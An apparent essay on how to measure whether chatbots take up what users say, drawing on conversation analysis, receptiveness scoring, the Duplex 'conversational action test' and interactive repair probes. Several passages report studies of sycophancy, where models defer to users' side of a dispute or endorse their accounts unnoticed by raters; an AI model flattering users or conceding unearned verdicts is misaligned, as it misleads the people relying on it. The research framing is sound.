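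In one interview, a student says that people will stop thinking of solutions themselves and start thinking of what to type into a machine. The bot calls this a "shift from problem solving to prompt engineering", which is a good upshot formulation, and agrees that it could change jobs. The student has reason to feel understood, but the bot then goes on to its next question and doesn't use the idea.

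Users sometimes want more than a pleasing reply. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), people credited a chatbot with understanding when it did more than repeat the user's words, for instance by remembering relevant details or recognising a feeling the user hadn't named. In *SENSE-7* (2025), more participants favoured an appropriate response than emotional understanding, and one remarked that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". A single rating of empathy or satisfaction may therefore hide a judgement about uptake that users could give if asked separately.

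### Uptake without agreement

Praise is another way to please a user. Suppose the student's message gets one of these replies:

- "That's a really insightful observation. You clearly know how you learn."
- "I doubt that reading is the problem. If you can follow every step at night, you may be forgetting why each step is there."

The first reply agrees with the student but would suit anyone who had explained a difficulty. The second identifies the student's diagnosis in order to reject it, and proposes a different cause that the student can dispute ("No, I get lost halfway through"). It shows more uptake, whether or not it is right. Disagreement doesn't guarantee uptake, since "No, that's wrong" would fit any claim.

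Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, distinguish engaging with someone's view from giving in to it. They measure "conversational receptiveness", the use of language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. GPT-5.6 Luna scores each reply from 0 to 4 on ten dimensions. Five raise the total: hedging, stressing common ground, acknowledging the other person's perspective, positive reframing and inviting the person to say more. Five lower it: negation, belittling words such as "just", explicit disagreement, hostility and confrontational questions.

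The rubric distinguishes acknowledging a view from conceding it. An accurate paraphrase of the person's stance or reasons counts as acknowledgement even if the reply goes on to disagree. Common ground has to be a specific shared concern, so "you're completely right" doesn't qualify. A generic "I understand" can score at most 2 for acknowledgement, but one clear, substantive acknowledgement also scores 2, so an empty phrase can earn as much credit as a short, accurate paraphrase.

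The receptiveness score is a weighted sum, with weights fitted to people's ratings of 2,860 texts. One clear acknowledgement adds 2 × 0.130 = 0.26, while hedging throughout adds 4 × 0.107 = 0.43. A cautious reply that ignores what the person said can therefore score higher than a blunt one that addresses it. The words "I disagree" also lower the score. The score is useful for separating how a reply is worded from whether it agrees, but it would be a poor measure of uptake.

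Isley and colleagues applied the score to Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were in the wrong and whose top comment said they were. Among replies that agreed with this verdict, the more receptive ones also scored higher on existing measures of "social sycophancy", which count features such as validation and positivity (a correlation of 0.64). When GPT-5.6 Terra reworded the human comments to be more receptive, the comments' sycophancy scores rose, although 98% kept the same verdict. Training a model to score low on these measures might therefore make it worse at acknowledging what users say.

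To measure real deference, the researchers gave each model the same dispute twice, once as the user's own story and once as a story about "Person A". The score works out as:

deference = ½ + ½ × (share of cases judged more leniently as the user's story − share judged more harshly)

A score of 0.5 means the model didn't favour the user overall, though it could have changed its verdict equally often in both directions. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

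Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude's deference score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Before the instruction, Claude was more often harsher on the user than more lenient, by 6 percentage points. Afterwards it was more often lenient, by 12 points. When the models wrote their answer first and then reworded it to be more receptive, the scores stayed close to their original values, at 0.48 and 0.50. A model can thus acknowledge a user's view without conceding it, but settling its verdict first seems to help.

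In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites that still told the writer they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewrites 1.50 points higher for human comments and 0.13 points higher for models' replies. The effect for human comments also held among people who thought the writer was in the wrong, so they weren't just siding with the writer. This shows that people can prefer one reply to another when both reach the same unwelcome verdict. The result doesn't show how much acknowledgement contributed, because the rewording changed several things at once, including the hostility of some human comments.

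People may also fail to notice when a reply simply takes the user's side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) scored about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Luna to Reddit posts. They distinguished soothing the person, reframing the situation and endorsing the person's account of what happened or who was to blame. When told to act as a close friend, the model endorsed more and reframed less than it did by default. When told to act as a therapist, it endorsed less and reframed more. Lay raters found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, and they spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified.

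A reply can take up what someone said by endorsing it or reframing it. "You're right, your sister should have asked first" and "She may have thought you'd offered" depend equally on the user's story. But the two replies could lead the conversation in opposite directions, and a helpfulness rating would show neither that difference nor how much either reply used the story.

### When restating is a service

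A restatement can satisfy one user and disappoint another. One participant in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* said that a conversation that offered nothing new was still useful as "validation that there isn't something I'm missing". Another participant got "lots of validation" but would have liked to be challenged.

Professionals also see value in restating what a client said. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, by Scholich and colleagues, the chatbot Replika told a client that it must be hard to balance wanting to be with his girlfriend against his family's wishes. A therapist called this a good reflection. The reply adds little, but it puts the two sides of the dilemma together, and the client could say which matters more to him.

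Sometimes restating what the user said counts as uptake. If someone writes, "My dog died this morning. I don't want advice, I just needed to tell someone," a list of ways to cope with grief would ignore the second sentence. A reply that says only "You lost him only this morning" adds almost no information, but it does what the person asked. Models seem to make some adjustment of this kind. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna soothed people 0.58 standard deviations more when they were venting than when they wanted advice, even though the posts didn't contain either word.

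A restatement also lets the user check how the model has read the message. This matters most before a long answer, where a misreading may be hard to find. But a restatement can expose a mistake only if it commits to one reading, as "You never write them from memory" does. A paraphrase that stays close to the user's words reveals less about how the model understood them.

Researchers don't appear to have tested whether restatements help users notice misunderstandings. They could give users the same faulty advice with no restatement, with a close paraphrase, or with a sentence that states the misreading, and then count how many users object. The close paraphrase might do harm. People who had answered an assistant's questions checked its replies less carefully, and an accurate summary could reassure users in the same way even when the advice that follows ignores what they said.

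Ratings might count against the most useful restatements. Fourteen of *PAIR*'s users valued its clarifying and follow-up questions, which let them refine its reading of what they said. But users' mood got slightly worse on average in sessions where they corrected the agent, while it improved in the others. The misreadings may have caused this, or people who felt worse may have been readier to object. Either way, a restatement that exposes a misreading invites a correction, and a developer who chose replies by how users felt afterwards could end up preferring those that left the misreading hidden.

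## Do conversation analysts accept such coding, and what tests do they propose instead?

The coding schemes, counts and model annotators described so far all turn talk into labels. Several of these labels, such as formulation and repair, come from conversation analysis, but conversation analysts have argued for decades about whether anyone should count them. Some now propose testing AI systems by examining short stretches of talk instead.

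### What a label can miss

The words of a turn don't determine what it does. *Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a German recording in which two students plan a flat to share. One says, "And preferably square-shaped, right?" The other says, "The mirror." The first answers, "No, the room," and laughs. The second student may have been checking what should be square, or may have misunderstood without noticing. If it was a check, the listener started the repair, and if it was a misunderstanding, the speaker did. A coder has to choose between these interpretations before labelling either turn.

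In a passage that Macbeth quotes in *CA and its heresies*, Schegloff warns newcomers to conversation analysis not to think the work is done once they have put a piece of talk in a category. He thought they often made this mistake. He calls categorizing "a taxonomic act, not an analytic one", because it doesn't show how the speakers brought the event about.

For his first published study, Schegloff examined about 500 recorded openings of telephone calls. In all but one, the person who answered spoke first. In the exception, someone picked up the phone and said nothing, so the caller said "Hello". Most coders would accept a rule with one exception in about 500 cases, but Schegloff replaced it with an account that explained them all. He concluded that the ringing phone is a summons, that the first "hello" answers it, and that a caller who hears no answer can summon again. In *Analyzing single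 episodes of interaction*, he argues that talk is orderly in each single case, not only on average.

In the interview *On conversation analysis*, Schegloff cites those 500 openings to answer the complaint that conversation analysts avoid large amounts of data. His doubts were about what people count, not about large collections. In *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation* (1993), he discusses the numerator (what qualifies as an instance), the denominator (what to divide by) and the domain (the kind of talk the data come from).

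The denominator matters most for studies of language models. A clarification question is relevant only where something is unclear, so the number of turns is a poor denominator. Suppose one assistant gets 100 messages, 10 of them ambiguous, and asks about 5 of those. Another gets 100 messages, 40 of them ambiguous, and asks about 10. The second assistant asks twice as often per message (10% against 5%) but half as often per ambiguous message (25% against 50%). Published rates of grounding acts are mostly per turn, so a difference between two collections may reflect how clear the messages were.

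Macbeth gives an example of counting that he thinks loses the phenomenon altogether. Hömke, Holler and Levinson filmed ten pairs of students talking in Dutch and timed the listeners' blinks. They found that 47.5% of the long blinks came just after the speaker had repaired their own words, compared with 6.5% of a sample of short blinks. They suggested that a long blink may signal to the speaker that no more explanation is needed. Macbeth objects that the 410-millisecond line between short and long blinks came from the statistics. Nothing in the transcript he re-examines shows the speakers treating a long blink differently from a short one.

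The association is too strong to dismiss, but Macbeth is right that it doesn't show what a blink does. Scores for uptake have the same weakness, because they can correlate with the judgements of outside raters even when nobody in the conversation treated the reply as building on anything.

### Coding that starts from cases

The best-known defence of coding comes from a conversation analyst, Stivers (2015). In *Coding social interaction*, she accepts that codes can oversimplify complex behaviour, but argues that they can be consistent with conversation analysis if they are based on earlier analysis of cases. Macbeth reports that she also says conversation analysts already rely on clear descriptions of types of turn, and on rough frequencies when they call something common or rare.

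Macbeth replies that coding serves questions from outside conversation analysis, such as whether a way of talking varies with age, gender or attitudes. This objection matters less for research on chatbots, because whether models take up what users tell them is already such a question. The codes should therefore be judged by whether researchers can use them to answer it.

Counting can also reveal patterns that a single case would not. Candace West found in 1984 that patients laugh more than doctors in medical consultations and mostly laugh alone, and the same pattern appears in Finnish consultations. The count doesn't show whether the patients' laughter invited the doctors to join in, so analysts still have to go back to the recordings.

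Later defenders of coding have set more specific conditions for it. In *From recordings to codes*, Stivers and Deppermann (2025) want codes to cover both how the speaker builds a turn (its composition) and where the turn comes in the sequence (its position). In *Finding codability*, Stivers and Rossi (2025) say that coding is valuable to conversation analysts only when it takes into account how the participants themselves treat what is being coded.

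The code "restates the message" describes only the composition of Reply B ("It sounds like you revise nightly but the proofs don't stick because you only read them"). A code that met the conditions would also record that B comes straight after a complaint, that it ends after the restatement, leaving the student room to answer, and what the student does next. B would then be coded differently if the student replied "yes" than if the student replied "well, I do copy them out sometimes".

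Such codes still have to stay the same, while the meaning of an action can change as people go on talking. Deppermann and Gubina (2025), in *Coding actions in social interaction*, think this tension is unavoidable. Coding schemes need clear, mutually exclusive labels, but a speaker and a listener may understand the same turn differently, and one turn may do several things. They also discuss actions that get no response. If the student closes the chat after reading B, there is no next turn to show how the student understood it.

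Healey and colleagues spent about twelve hours choosing and analysing four examples of repair, while applying a simple protocol of yes-or-no questions to the same four takes less than an hour, including instruction. But only about 75% of the protocol's labels match an expert's, and the protocol deliberately leaves out fourth-position repair, such as Loes's "Oh, you want one", because it is so rare.

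Coding is now an accepted method in conversation analysis, though not everyone welcomes it. *The Cambridge Handbook of Methods in Conversation Analysis* includes a step-by-step guide, Robinson's *Coding and Statistically Associating Inter-Action to Advance Conversation-Analytic Findings* (2024). In *Transforming interactional structures into codes*, Spiess (2025) sees the debate moving from whether to combine coding with conversation analysis to how. Analysts still debate the labels themselves, and IDS Mannheim's *Diverse Veröffentlichungen* lists a 2026 journal issue on the challenges of sorting actions into categories at all.

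The objection is therefore strongest against codes that depend on wording alone. These include any count of phrases like "it sounds like", and the repair labels from model annotators that relied on wording and missed the surrounding talk.

### The Conversational Action Test

Some conversation analysts have turned from labelling to testing. In *The conversational action test*, Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) examined calls made by Google Duplex, a voice agent that Google introduced in 2018 and has since withdrawn. Duplex phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. The researchers transcribed every Duplex call they could find in public, which came to five complete calls and some fragments. They compared these with people's calls to doctors' surgeries, vets and a university, taken from collections of between 100 and 3,000 recordings.

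For each practice, the researchers described how people do it, stated an observable sign that someone has managed it, and looked for that sign in the Duplex calls. To open a service call, for example, a caller has to return any greeting and then give the reason for calling, which Duplex did.

In several calls Duplex also summoned the answerer a second time, as the caller did in Schegloff's exceptional case. In one, a restaurant employee answers the phone and says good evening. After a short pause Duplex says "Hello?", the employee says "Hello" again, and Duplex asks for a table. People repeat a summons when they haven't heard an answer or when both have spoken at once. Duplex met the criterion, because the opening restarted and the call went on. But Albert and colleagues call its use of the practice relatively crude, and see it as a way of getting past a moment when the agent might have been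 caught out.

Duplex's "um" was more impressive. Google's developers had described such sounds as a way to cover processing delays, and journalists admired them as a human touch. Human callers often say "um" just before they give their reason for calling, and Duplex tended to put it in the same place, even when a second "hello" had delayed the reason. Albert and colleagues suggest that machine learning may have found this little-known pattern in large numbers of recorded calls. Other "ums" in the calls seemed out of place.

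The findings on repair are the most relevant to uptake. In one call, Duplex asks a restaurant for a table on "Wednesday the seventh". The employee mishears the date as a number of people and asks, "For seven people?" Duplex says it's for four people. The employee asks when, suggesting today or tonight, and Duplex says next Wednesday at six. The repair succeeds by the basic criterion because the booking moves forward, but Duplex corrected the number without dealing with the mishearing.

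Albert and colleagues conclude that Duplex responded less precisely than people do to the specific trouble a listener points out. Their other two examples are less convincing. When asked "Sorry, what day?", Duplex gave both the day and the date, and when asked to start a phone number again, it began with "The number is". Many helpful people would do the same. Even in the restaurant call, "it's for four people" answers the employee's question, and a human caller might not have noticed where the seven came from.

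The material also limits what anyone can conclude. Google published most of the calls to promote Duplex and seems to have edited them, and human workers handled up to a quarter of the calls in its booking service. Five calls can show that an agent sometimes manages a practice, but not how often.

### Why the test has no pass mark for humanness

Albert and colleagues say that their test evaluates actions rather than agents. An agent can manage an opening but handle a repair badly, and it would make little sense to combine these results into a verdict on whether it is human or intelligent. They also think such verdicts explain little, because a judge who mistakes a program for a person doesn't show how the program passed for one.

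Their best argument rests on Lenny, a program that wastes the time of telephone salespeople. Lenny has no speech recognition. It plays 16 recorded remarks in the voice of a slow, elderly Australian man, starting the next one whenever the caller stops talking. The script includes phrases such as "by the way", which excuse a remark that doesn't follow from what the caller said, and reports of trouble on the line. Callers very consistently take Lenny for a person. Albert and colleagues infer that passing as human may depend more on what people expect from a phone call than on sophisticated technology.

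Lenny is also a useful check on any measure of uptake. Its words can't depend on anything the caller said, so it never takes anything up if uptake is defined as dependence. Yet a call to Lenny can meet the criterion of moving on after trouble, because Lenny's line "Hello? Are you there?" often restarts the conversation. A test of uptake must therefore require more than that the conversation continues.

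### Probing a short sequence

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Interactive probes*, propose testing dialogue systems on action sequences, such as a question, a request to repeat it and the repair. They point out that the usual ratings of humanness, coherence or fluency don't target particular abilities and seldom show developers what to change. Rating a single reply can't show whether a repair worked, and rating a whole conversation can show that something went wrong but not where. They sketch their first probes for storytelling and repair, which are common among people but hard for dialogue systems.

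An invented example shows how a repair probe could work:

1. The student tells a model about two proofs, first one about √2 and then one about prime numbers. The model replies, "Close the book and write out the first proof."
2. The researcher continues from this point in three separate ways, each locating the trouble more exactly than the last.
3. The researcher checks whether each reply fixes the part the student asked about.
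4. The student writes, "Done. I got stuck halfway," and the researcher checks whether the model's advice concerns the proof about √2.

| The student's next message | What the student needs | A reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry?" | The instruction again | Repeats or simplifies the whole instruction |
| "Which one?" | The name of the proof | "The one about √2" |
| "The one about primes?" | A correction | "No, the one about √2" |

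A model that sent a complete revision plan all three times might keep the student happy, but its replies wouldn't depend on what the student had asked. A model that answered "yes" to the last question would be agreeing instead of repairing. The fourth step matters because a model could give the right name and then fail to use it later.

Probes are limited because the person asking isn't really confused, and people with nothing at stake talk differently. Albert and colleagues illustrate this with mystery shoppers who phone a vet pretending to own a pet. Real owners answered questions about their animals fluently, while the mystery shoppers delayed or stumbled. A scripted "Sorry?" may likewise lack the clues that a confused student would give. Probes work well for comparing models under the same conditions but poorly for finding out what troubles users have.

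### A reply that does nine things

Longer replies make it harder to say what a model has done. In one recorded call to a holiday company, a woman explains why she isn't using the website, joking about being "a lady of a certain age". The salesperson laughs and lets her go on. She says she doesn't know what she has pressed now, gets another laugh, and says she is trying to make a booking. Her joke leads up to the request, and the salesperson recognises this and gives her time to make it.

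Conversation analysts tried her opening remark on two kinds of program. A bank's chatbot didn't understand it. One version sent her to another chat or to the phone line, and a more recent one asked her to try again. An OpenAI model understood that she was having trouble with the website, and its reply did all of the following:

- greeted her
- said "Oh", as people do on learning something
- told her not to worry
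- sympathised about frustrating websites
- assured her that she had come to the right place
- told her she could put the computer away and rest her eyes
- offered to handle the technical work
- proposed that the two of them just talk
- asked where she wanted to go and on what dates

Much of this depends on what she said. The remark about putting the computer away would make no sense to someone who hadn't mentioned one, and the closing questions correctly assume that she wants a holiday. A coder who looks only at the two turns would therefore find more uptake in the reply than in the salesperson's laugh.

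The laugh left room for her to go on from her remark and say what she wanted in her own way. The model's long reply contained a guess at what she wanted and a request for the details. This would save time if the guess was right, and some customers would prefer it. But if she had phoned to cancel a holiday, she would first have had to correct the guess.

Conversation analysts can describe this difference, but they traditionally don't grade talk, so their analysis doesn't establish which response is better. They can also point to human sales calls in which the seller assumes too much or the customer rambles, and these involve the same turn-taking and repair as any other call. Anyone who wants to call the model's reply a failure has to add their own standard, such as how much work the reply left for the customer.

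### Moving the categories to typed chat

Typing removes some of the evidence that the categories rest on. In speech, a delay before "yes" can be a sign of reluctance, and a listener can come in before the speaker has finished. In a typed chat, a two-minute gap may mean that the user has doubts or has stepped away, so it is harder for an analyst to decide whether the user really accepted a summary.

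Speaking to a model doesn't necessarily restore this evidence. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, studied visitors talking to a museum robot in 2022 and people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025. Such systems commonly treated silence after speech as the end of a turn, so a listener's "uh huh" could set off a new reply. People organised their talk around the risk that anything they said would trigger one. A user's silence while such an agent talks may therefore only show that the user has learned not to interrupt it. Voice models that listen while they speak, such as PersonaPlex, don't have to work this way.

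The loss is serious for continuers and pauses, but much less so for categories that depend on the order of messages. A user can still type "No, I mean the exercises", and the model's next answer will still show whether it has changed the right part. Third-position repair therefore transfers well to chat. Formulations transfer if the model stops after its summary, but it often continues.

Long replies are a bigger problem, because the next turn no longer shows how the user took each part. If the woman had answered the OpenAI model with "Spain, in June", she would have answered its questions but not responded directly to the greeting, the sympathy, the reassurance, the offer or the proposal. Her silence about them could mean that she agreed, didn't care or hadn't read them. Clayman and Heritage (2025), in *Coding Social Interaction*, list compound cases among the problems coders have to solve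 before they can count anything, and a chatbot may produce one in nearly every message.

Coders can give the whole reply one label or label each sentence. With a single label, a reply that is mostly padding can be rated well because of one useful sentence. Labeling sentences separately treats them as if the user had a chance to respond to each. Researchers could give users that chance by showing some of them only the first part of a reply, such as a summary, and recording what they write back. If many users correct a summary when it stands alone but not when advice follows it, misunderstandings are going uncorrected in the long replies.

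### Display without understanding

Another doubt is that a model may display an understanding it doesn't have. Conversation analysts can answer that they never claimed to know what anyone is thinking, and that the proof procedure applies to a model's replies as it does to a person's.

This is a good answer for describing a conversation, but Lenny shows its limit. An analyst with a recording can correctly report that a salesperson treated Lenny's remarks as replies, but would be wrong to add that the remarks responded to what the salesperson said, since Lenny would have played the same ones to anybody. The recording alone may not reveal that the remarks were fixed in advance.

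Analysts who give this answer also give up any claim about the next conversation. As the Pacific Palisades example showed, one good reply from a model is weaker evidence that the next will be good than the same reply from a person would be, and analysts can't strengthen that evidence if they say nothing about what lies behind a display.

The earlier check for dependence can make up for some of this. Researchers can rerun a conversation with a model and change one message, which nobody can do with a recorded call between two people. Conversation analysts prefer to study conversations that would have happened anyway, and Macbeth objects to laboratory methods as well as to coding. But an analyst can still examine each rerun turn by turn.
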